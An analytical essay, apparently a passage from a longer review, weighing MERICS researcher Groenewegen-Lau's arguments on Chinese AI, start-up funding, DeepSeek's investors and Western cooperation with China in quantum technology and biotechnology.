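By 2026 Chinese companies dominated open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. MERICS's *China's AI competition strategy*, a 2026 comment that quotes Groenewegen-Lau's colleague Wendy Chang, reports that Chinese models had been downloaded more than American ones on the platform Hugging Face since late 2025. The seven best open-weight models were all Chinese. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 at a promotional price that was a small fraction of what North American competitors charged.

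Chang describes this as an alternative way for Chinese companies to keep competing globally, even if it doesn't bring immediate profits. The models are good and efficient but not the best available. Companies that host them often keep the revenue, so a Chinese developer can have millions of users abroad and earn little from them.

American businesses are among those users. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Their examples, according to The Record, were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this adoption a security risk and want to limit it, so they have some reason to stress how widespread it is. But companies paying for results would not choose bad models.

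None of this refutes Groenewegen-Lau. His article begins with an impressive Chinese model and argues that the conditions behind it are disappearing, so the same few companies could keep releasing impressive models for some time without contradicting him. Wide use without much profit even fits his argument, since companies in that position depend on investors. A lasting revival of private funding under the present system would count against him, as would evidence that the successful companies owed their success to state money.

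The "AI+" programme is also inconclusive evidence. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices in key fields by 2027. The programme encourages businesses, households and government offices to use AI, which could create the customers that start-ups need. But it came after DeepSeek's breakthrough, so it can't have caused it, and an adoption target can be met with software that nobody finds useful.

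### The funding revival

The decline he described continued at first. Crunchbase still found Chinese start-up funding "far below historical highs" in 2025, in an article reposted by CryptoRank. Funding then rose sharply, to 16.5 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026, according to another Crunchbase article on CryptoRank. That is half of the total for all of 2024, in the same data series that Groenewegen-Lau used.

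Chinese sources show an even larger recovery. AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half*. In the third quarter, Caijing counted 3,566 deals of all kinds worth 425 billion yuan, up 74 percent in value from a year earlier. Groenewegen-Lau had seen little that would revive the start-up scene, but that forecast proved wrong on funding within about a year.

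However, the recovery is concentrated in AI and robotics. TMTPost's *前三季度中国股权投资市场投资超9300亿元，AI与机器人领域投资暴涨超200%* reports that equity investment from January to September 2026 rose 27.5 percent to 936 billion yuan, while investment in AI and robotics rose 212 percent to more than 400 billion. If both percentages measure the amount invested, investment in everything else fell by more than a tenth.

Young companies have also gained less than the totals suggest. Since 2024 Beijing has told investors to "invest early, small, long-term and in hard sciences", but early-stage investment in AI was 3.3 billion dollars in 2025, down from 10.4 billion in 2021, according to Tng and George. In the third quarter of 2026, 43 deals of more than 1 billion yuan made up 46 percent of the investment that Caijing counted. But seed funding, the earliest kind, grew by 85 percent across Asia in the first quarter, so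 young companies may soon find it easier to raise money.

Funding totals can't show whether he was right about unicorns, because one enormous deal can raise the total without increasing the number of unicorns. The 43 large deals suggest he may have been too pessimistic. An investor who pays $150 million for a tenth of a company values it at $1.5 billion, so many of these companies are probably unicorns. But some of them already were, and his forecast was about how many new ones would appear.

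Foreign investors have returned, but only to a few companies. *2026 APAC Private Capital Outlook* (Tan, Tng and George, 2026) reports that deals with at least one foreign participant made up 47.7 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in the first half of 2026, up from 25.8 percent in 2025. These deals were only about a tenth of the total by number, and AI accounted for much of their value. The value percentages include Chinese investors' money in the same deals, so the foreign share of the capital is smaller.

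These investors can again hope to sell their shares, now mainly in Hong Kong, which Tng and George describe as the dominant place for Chinese AI companies to list. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, was worth $2.5 billion in February 2024, when Alibaba and the venture firm HongShan led its funding round. According to *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon 2026), by July 2026 the company was reportedly close to raising money at a valuation of just over $30 billion and preparing to list in Hong Kong within six months. Hong Kong listings have partly replaced the New York listings whose loss Groenewegen-Lau blamed for the decline.

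It is less clear how much of the revival is private. State-backed investors took part in 1,789 deals in the third quarter of 2026, just over half of the total and the highest share so far, and they were 13 of the 20 most active investors. Groenewegen-Lau had predicted this growing role. Tng and George, however, count government-linked investors in just over 140 AI deals in 2025, and venture capital firms in more than 1,200. Part of the gap comes from labelling, because a venture firm that manages state money can be counted in either group. State-backed investors may also take part in a deal without providing most of the money.

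DeepSeek showed that Chinese AI companies could compete, and investors of every kind may have wanted a share for that reason. Beijing could claim instead that its money drew private investors in, as it had promised. The timing fits both explanations, but the first is simpler.

### Who funds DeepSeek now

DeepSeek no longer depends on its founder's hedge fund alone. Dina (2026) reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* that the company closed a funding round of more than 7 billion dollars in June 2026. Liang put in a controlling share, and the largest outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, both private. Dina calls this DeepSeek's first outside funding, though Tng and George list a 700 million dollar round in August 2025.

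State institutions joined DeepSeek's investors in the autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported in October that the next round included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites company records published in November that name two state-owned telecom operators, China Mobile and China Telecom, and an entity under the state-linked broker Citic Securities. The round valued DeepSeek at about $92 billion.

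The new investors hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through a partnership. China Mobile and the Citic entity each supplied about 7.7 percent of the partnership's money, so each holds roughly 1.3 percent of the company. Tencent and CATL's funds each put in more. Private investors appear to have supplied most of the money in the round, even allowing for China Telecom and some state money inside other funds.

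So far this supports Groenewegen-Lau on the origins of DeepSeek's success, because the state companies bought in after DeepSeek's models had made it famous. But it goes against his expectation that private money would stay away while the state's role grew. State shareholders' influence on what DeepSeek does will depend less on the size of their stakes than on the terms they obtained, such as buyback rights or a say in which chips it uses. Company records don't list those terms.

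## When should Europe and the United States work with Chinese science?

Foreigners who work with Chinese laboratories and companies also have to consider what the state wants from the collaboration. In 2023 Groenewegen-Lau and Laha warned European universities and companies that their Chinese partners faced growing pressure to contribute to self-reliance. The same key R&D programme now supports both basic science and commercial products, so a European who joins a project for the science may also be helping a future competitor. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha expected cooperation to become "more political, limited, and transactional", but they called China an attractive partner and did not advise anyone to leave.

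A year later Groenewegen-Lau found that foreign companies hardly appear in Beijing's long-term plans, where the outside world is either a source of risk or a market for Chinese exports. He thinks foreign companies can still win over local officials, especially by working closely with local suppliers, and that China may never fully carry out the plans. He still advises Western governments and companies to prepare for them. Plans are poor evidence of how Beijing will treat a particular company, so his later work with Gunter, which draws on companies' experience, is more useful here.

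### Foreign companies in China

Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter compare Beijing's treatment of foreign companies to the sections of an aeroplane. Companies in "business class" have strategic technology well ahead of anything Chinese, so Beijing offers them full ownership, land, tax breaks and help in patent disputes. Companies in "economy class", such as makers of consumer goods, get fewer favours but can usually stay because they bring jobs and tax revenue. Companies in the "cargo hold" have strategic technology that no longer leads. Beijing neglects them or pushes them out, sometimes as soon as a Chinese rival's product is good enough. Their examples are high-speed rail, 5G equipment and electric vehicles.

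The scheme works well for suppliers to the chip industry but understates the risk to carmakers. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter class cars as less strategic, which should make carmakers fairly safe, but their examples of foreigners losing out include electric vehicles. They also write that a technology's strategic importance rarely changes, but expect cars to become more strategic because of batteries and connected vehicles.

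Many companies are staying anyway. In a survey by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, 61 percent of respondents were investing more in innovation in China and 24 percent were investing less. Local rivals put strong pressure on price for 95 percent of respondents, but on quality for only 11 percent. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter argue that price pressure leads to quality pressure, because companies with shrinking profits have less to spend on research.

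Many companies separate their Chinese operations from the rest of the business so that they can keep running if trade breaks down. But a research centre that serves only China does little for Europe, and European officials asked Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter what citizens gain from such centres. Chinese companies mostly export finished goods and keep their core technology at home, partly because Beijing restricts its export.

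The report's advice therefore depends on the industry. Chip suppliers that refuse to move their technology to China lose sales, and deserve more support from European governments. Carmakers can work with Chinese companies to catch up in batteries and software. The report also suggests a "grand bargain", in which companies would get deregulation and targeted industrial policy if they acted more like European companies and less like multinationals in China. It doesn't specify what they would have to give up or who would enforce the deal.

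### Ending quantum research with China

Quantum technology uses the behaviour of very small particles. Quantum computers may one day do calculations that ordinary computers cannot, including those needed to break common forms of encryption. Quantum communication sends encryption keys in a way that reveals any eavesdropper.

Groenewegen-Lau gave his strictest advice in *Europe must end its quantum technology research with China*, a comment MERICS dates to 25 June 2024. A month earlier, the United States had put all the major Chinese quantum organisations on its Entity List, which restricts their purchases of American products. European partners who supplied the missing parts would run legal and political risks. His main argument, though, is that the military uses of quantum technology could be so transformative that Europe has to exclude Chinese partners from publicly funded quantum projects.

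His model was nuclear science, where cooperation with China continues only in a handful of experimental physics projects. He also wanted all European countries to list critical quantum components as dual-use (having both civilian and military uses), so that exporters would need permits. For equipment too common to list, he wanted Europe to be able to block sales to particular companies and institutes.

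The comment mostly assumes the military danger. Groenewegen-Lau and Hmaidi make a fuller case in a December 2024 MERICS report. They describe Chinese quantum technology as largely state-run, with public institutes doing the fundamental research and the first applications in defence and security. Government spending comes to about 15 billion dollars, compared with pledges of about 12 billion in Europe. Only 22 Chinese quantum companies had received venture capital since 2017, and Alibaba and Baidu closed their quantum computing teams in 2023.

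A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, criticises Westerners for often belittling China's commercial quantum sector. It cites an industry alliance that has grown to more than 90 members since 2022. Joining an alliance takes little commitment, so membership is weaker evidence than investment.

The report's most striking evidence is China's quantum communication network, which is 12,000 kilometres long and includes two satellites. The leading Western projects were a network around Geneva and a pilot between banks on the American East Coast. The Chinese network's length proves that China can build one, but is weak evidence of demand. QuantumCTek, which supplies the core equipment, relies on public-sector clients. It had never made a profit when it listed in Shanghai in 2020, although it later claimed more than 700,000 users. The United States still leads in quantum computing.

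Europe helped China get this far. Pan Jianwei, the physicist at the centre of the Chinese effort, took his doctorate in Vienna under Anton Zeilinger, who later won a Nobel Prize, and worked in Heidelberg before returning to China in 2008. This is good evidence that joint research strengthened China in the past, but weaker evidence that a ban would work now. The report also says that the general principles are clear, scientists publish their research openly, and most of the remaining problems are in engineering and funding. If so, keeping European physicists away would slow China only a little. Equipment probably matters more, and the Chinese company Origin Quantum used German equipment to build its quantum computer.

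### The refrigerator problem

Equipment is also hard to control. Many quantum computers need a dilution refrigerator to keep them close to absolute zero. Finnish, British and American companies held 70 percent of the world market, which made these refrigerators look like an ideal way to cut China off, but the three countries did not impose controls at the same time. In 2022, after Britain refused one of its own companies an export licence, a Beijing institute bought three refrigerators from the Finnish company Bluefors for 18 million yuan. The United States issued its restrictions only in September 2024, after five years of rumours, and Finland still had not finished its control list when the report came out.

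By then QuantumCTek had announced factory production of a Chinese refrigerator with 450 microwatts of cooling power at 0.1 kelvin, and a 1,000-microwatt machine was in development. The British, American and Canadian controls start above 600 microwatts. The announcement came seven months before the American rule, so that rule can't have caused it, though the rumours and the British refusal may have. Europe and its allies still gave China a reason and the time to build its own machines.

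Groenewegen-Lau and Hmaidi conclude that protection is not enough. Europe is strong in quantum research but has little private investment, and its differing national security rules make it hard for a start-up funded in one country to list its shares in another. They want governments to pay for deployment, hire people who understand the technology, and help European companies shape technical standards. They also leave more room for diplomacy than the June comment did, since scientists collaborated on fundamental physics even during the Cold War. But they warn that confining a quantum computer to harmless uses is much harder than keeping nuclear fuel out of weapons.

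European policy has moved partly in this direction. A July 2025 strategy aims to make Europe one of the world's quantum leaders by 2030, according to Ifri (2026), a French think tank. Meanwhile, Chinese companies have started selling to Europe. MERICS's *China starts exporting quantum computers as its systems become more competitive* describes a planned centre in Málaga that would use Origin Quantum's technology, and small Chinese machines at two Italian universities. Origin was also preparing to export its own refrigerator. Such purchases risk making Europe reliant on Chinese technology, and excluding Chinese scientists from European projects does not prevent them.

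### Biotechnology: cooperate and insure

Groenewegen-Lau is much more open to cooperation in biotechnology. In *Lab leader, market ascender*, an April 2025 MERICS report, he and Alexander Brown see more room for global collaboration there than in some other critical technologies. Because the Chinese government holds down drug prices, the country's research has outgrown its home market, and its best companies need foreign money and customers. Europe also gains, since Chinese state support lowers the cost and risk of finding new drugs. He and Brown write that continuing this arrangement is broadly in Europe's interest.

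In testimony to the US-China commission two months later, he put the value of Western companies' licensing deals to develop and sell Chinese drugs at 41.5 billion dollars in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2023. The companies' own patents are expiring, and, as Groenewegen-Lau puts it, "the West is buying time, and China is buying runway". The April report puts upfront payments for experimental Chinese drugs at just over 2.5 billion dollars to November 2024. The two totals come from different databases, but they suggest that most of the 41.5 billion dollars depends on the drugs' later success.

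Most of these drugs are also improvements on existing ones. Only 10.5 percent of the products Chinese companies licensed out were first in class, meaning they work in a new way. Groenewegen-Lau sums this up as one part frontier science to four parts fast following, but his figures give more than eight parts fast following to each part frontier science. An improved drug can still be valuable to patients, especially if it is cheaper.

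The testimony's figure for American dependence needs more care. He told the commission that 79 percent of American companies store cell banks or plasmids (starting materials for biological drugs) in China for at least one programme, and would need two to eight years to duplicate the capacity elsewhere. His footnote cites a May 2024 news story about a trade association's survey. According to the April report, the survey found that 79 percent of 124 American biotech companies work with contract manufacturers based in China. That is still heavy reliance, but a company can hire a Chinese manufacturer without keeping materials there that would take years to replace.

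Europe has a similar problem with basic medicines. In 2021 China supplied about 79 percent, by volume, of the European Union's imports of active ingredients for antibiotics.

The commission also asked Groenewegen-Lau about the worst case, and he described the release of a new pathogen, by accident or on purpose, perhaps during a war. American investigators would need genetic data from the place where the outbreak began, but Chinese law restricts sending such data abroad, and the United States might by then have too few experts to tell a natural outbreak from an attack. He cites a 2017 Chinese military text that discusses "specific ethnic genetic attacks" as a future option, and official plans to give the military access to civilian laboratories. These are reasons for concern, but not evidence that China has such a weapon. The scenario also has little to do with buying Chinese cancer drugs,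 unless that trade erodes American expertise.

He therefore suggested talking to Beijing, as governments do about nuclear weapons, to keep misunderstandings from escalating. Most of his other recommendations are a kind of insurance:

- tax credits for American factories that make biological drugs
- a rolling five-year inventory of drug ingredients for which China supplies more than half of imports
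- a list of dangerous dependencies, updated every six months
- a 48-hour exercise every two years that simulates a complete halt in Chinese exports of drug ingredients

He calls these steps "insulation" and says none is meant to sever scientific links. But his proposal to bar federal contracts with companies subject to China's rules on human genetic material might do so anyway. Companies that run clinical trials in China probably fall under those rules, and 29 percent of new trials worldwide had a Chinese site in 2023, so the ban could apply to many Western drug makers.

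The report for Europeans begins with the benefits of cooperation, while the testimony, given at a hearing on Chinese threats to American security, focuses on dependence. But the testimony also warns that drug development would slow down everywhere without China's lower costs.

Companies have continued to invest in China. In March 2026, Groenewegen-Lau reported in *AstraZeneca’s R&D bet makes China a pharma innovation hub*, published by MERICS, that the British drug maker would put 15 billion dollars into Chinese research and production through 2030. He wrote that this put China on a par with the United States and Europe as an innovation hub for the company. Weeks earlier, Washington had passed the BIOSECURE Act, which limits the role of Chinese companies in American biotechnology research, and the European Commission had published a draft Biotech Act to protect its own industry. AstraZeneca's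 pledge shows that a large drug maker expects to gain from Chinese research despite these measures, though it doesn't prove that they will fail.

### The case for open science

Many scientists think governments should interfere less. Wyss (2025) argues in *European science should be a bridge to China, not a wall* that pandemics and climate change require more cooperation, and that a scientific advance in one country benefits all the others. Ramon Wyss, a professor at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, sits on an advisory board at a Shanghai university, so he knows Chinese science well and has a stake in continued cooperation. He accepts that cooperation carries risks, but wants universities and individual researchers to take responsibility for them, with advice from a specialist board. He says a new bureaucracy to vet projects would make research less efficient.

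Some quantum scientists agree with him. At a MERICS meeting of about 20 researchers in 2024, many worried about China's intentions, but others warned that rash restrictions by non-specialists would slow fundamental research with no military use. Groenewegen-Lau's nuclear comparison gives that warning some support, since China takes part in ITER, the international fusion project.

Wyss partly admits a weakness in his remedy. He mentions reports that some Chinese institutions hide their military links, and a researcher cannot take responsibility for a link she cannot discover. His claim that everyone benefits from science is also stronger for published discoveries than for engineering skills, which a country can keep to itself.

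In *Europe's research dilemma* (2026), Groenewegen-Lau's colleagues Junusova and Hmaidi propose checking each project. They argue that most Chinese research organisations now have ties to the military or state security, so checking the partner alone cannot separate dangerous projects from harmless ones. Their example is Earth observation satellites, which help scientists find sources of emissions and help armies find targets. Checking each project is more precise than a ban, but it requires the bureaucracy that Wyss fears. Junusova and Hmaidi also concede that it will be expensive.

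In February 2026 the European Commission barred Chinese organisations from direct funding under Horizon Europe, its main research programme. The ban is broader than what Groenewegen-Lau asked for in quantum technology because it covers other fields too, but weaker because Chinese scientists can still join some projects if their own government pays. National governments also spend far more on research than Horizon does, and most have not made the recommended security checks legally binding.

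### Is there a consistent rule?

Groenewegen-Lau's advice varies with the risk he sees in each field.

| Field | Main risk | What the West gains | His advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum technology | China's military learns from Europe | Joint basic research, use of costly Chinese satellites | Exclude Chinese partners from public projects |
| Biotechnology | China can cut off supplies | Cheaper and faster drug development | Cooperate, but secure supplies |
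| Chip industry | European companies lose their lead | Sales in China | Help companies keep technology at home |
| Cars | Europe depends on Chinese parts | Batteries and software | Cooperate to catch up |

Military use alone can't explain these answers, because a pathogen is at least as frightening as a quantum computer. Who leads can't explain them either, because he recommends exclusion in quantum communication even though China is ahead there and Europe could learn from it.

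A better explanation is that he sees a different danger in each field. In quantum technology he mainly fears that knowledge will leak out of Europe, which exclusion directly addresses. In biotechnology he mainly fears dependence on China, which stockpiles and new factories can reduce while the research continues. Europe and the United States also have some bargaining power in biotechnology, because China's drug developers need Western buyers, whereas its quantum companies sell mostly to the state.

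This makes his advice fairly consistent, but the rule would be more convincing if he applied it within fields. Some quantum research has no obvious military use, and some work on pathogens is too dangerous to share. Both are reasons to check projects one at a time.

### Where AI would fall

In *AI entanglements*, Arcesati, Chang, Hmaidi and von Carnap studied how closely European and Chinese AI research are linked. MERICS (2023) argued that European policymakers need a better picture of existing research and commercial ties to encourage the right kinds of collaboration and judge the risks. Counting joint papers would not be enough, because a paper on tumour scans would count the same as one on tracking people in a crowd.

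Groenewegen-Lau gives no rule for AI in his field-by-field advice, so the following is an inference from his criteria. AI resembles quantum technology in that it is hard to confine to harmless uses. In other ways it is closer to biotechnology, because private companies lead, most users are civilians, and Chinese developers want customers abroad. In the June 2024 comment he wrote that Europe was better placed in quantum technology than in AI, which means it has less of a lead to protect in AI and more to learn.

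Groenewegen-Lau's criteria would probably favour European cooperation on subjects such as medical AI, and rule it out with military laboratories or on surveillance. Europe's main risk with Chinese open-weight models is dependence, which it can limit by keeping alternatives available. The United States would have reason to be stricter, because its companies have the strongest models and more unpublished knowledge to lose.
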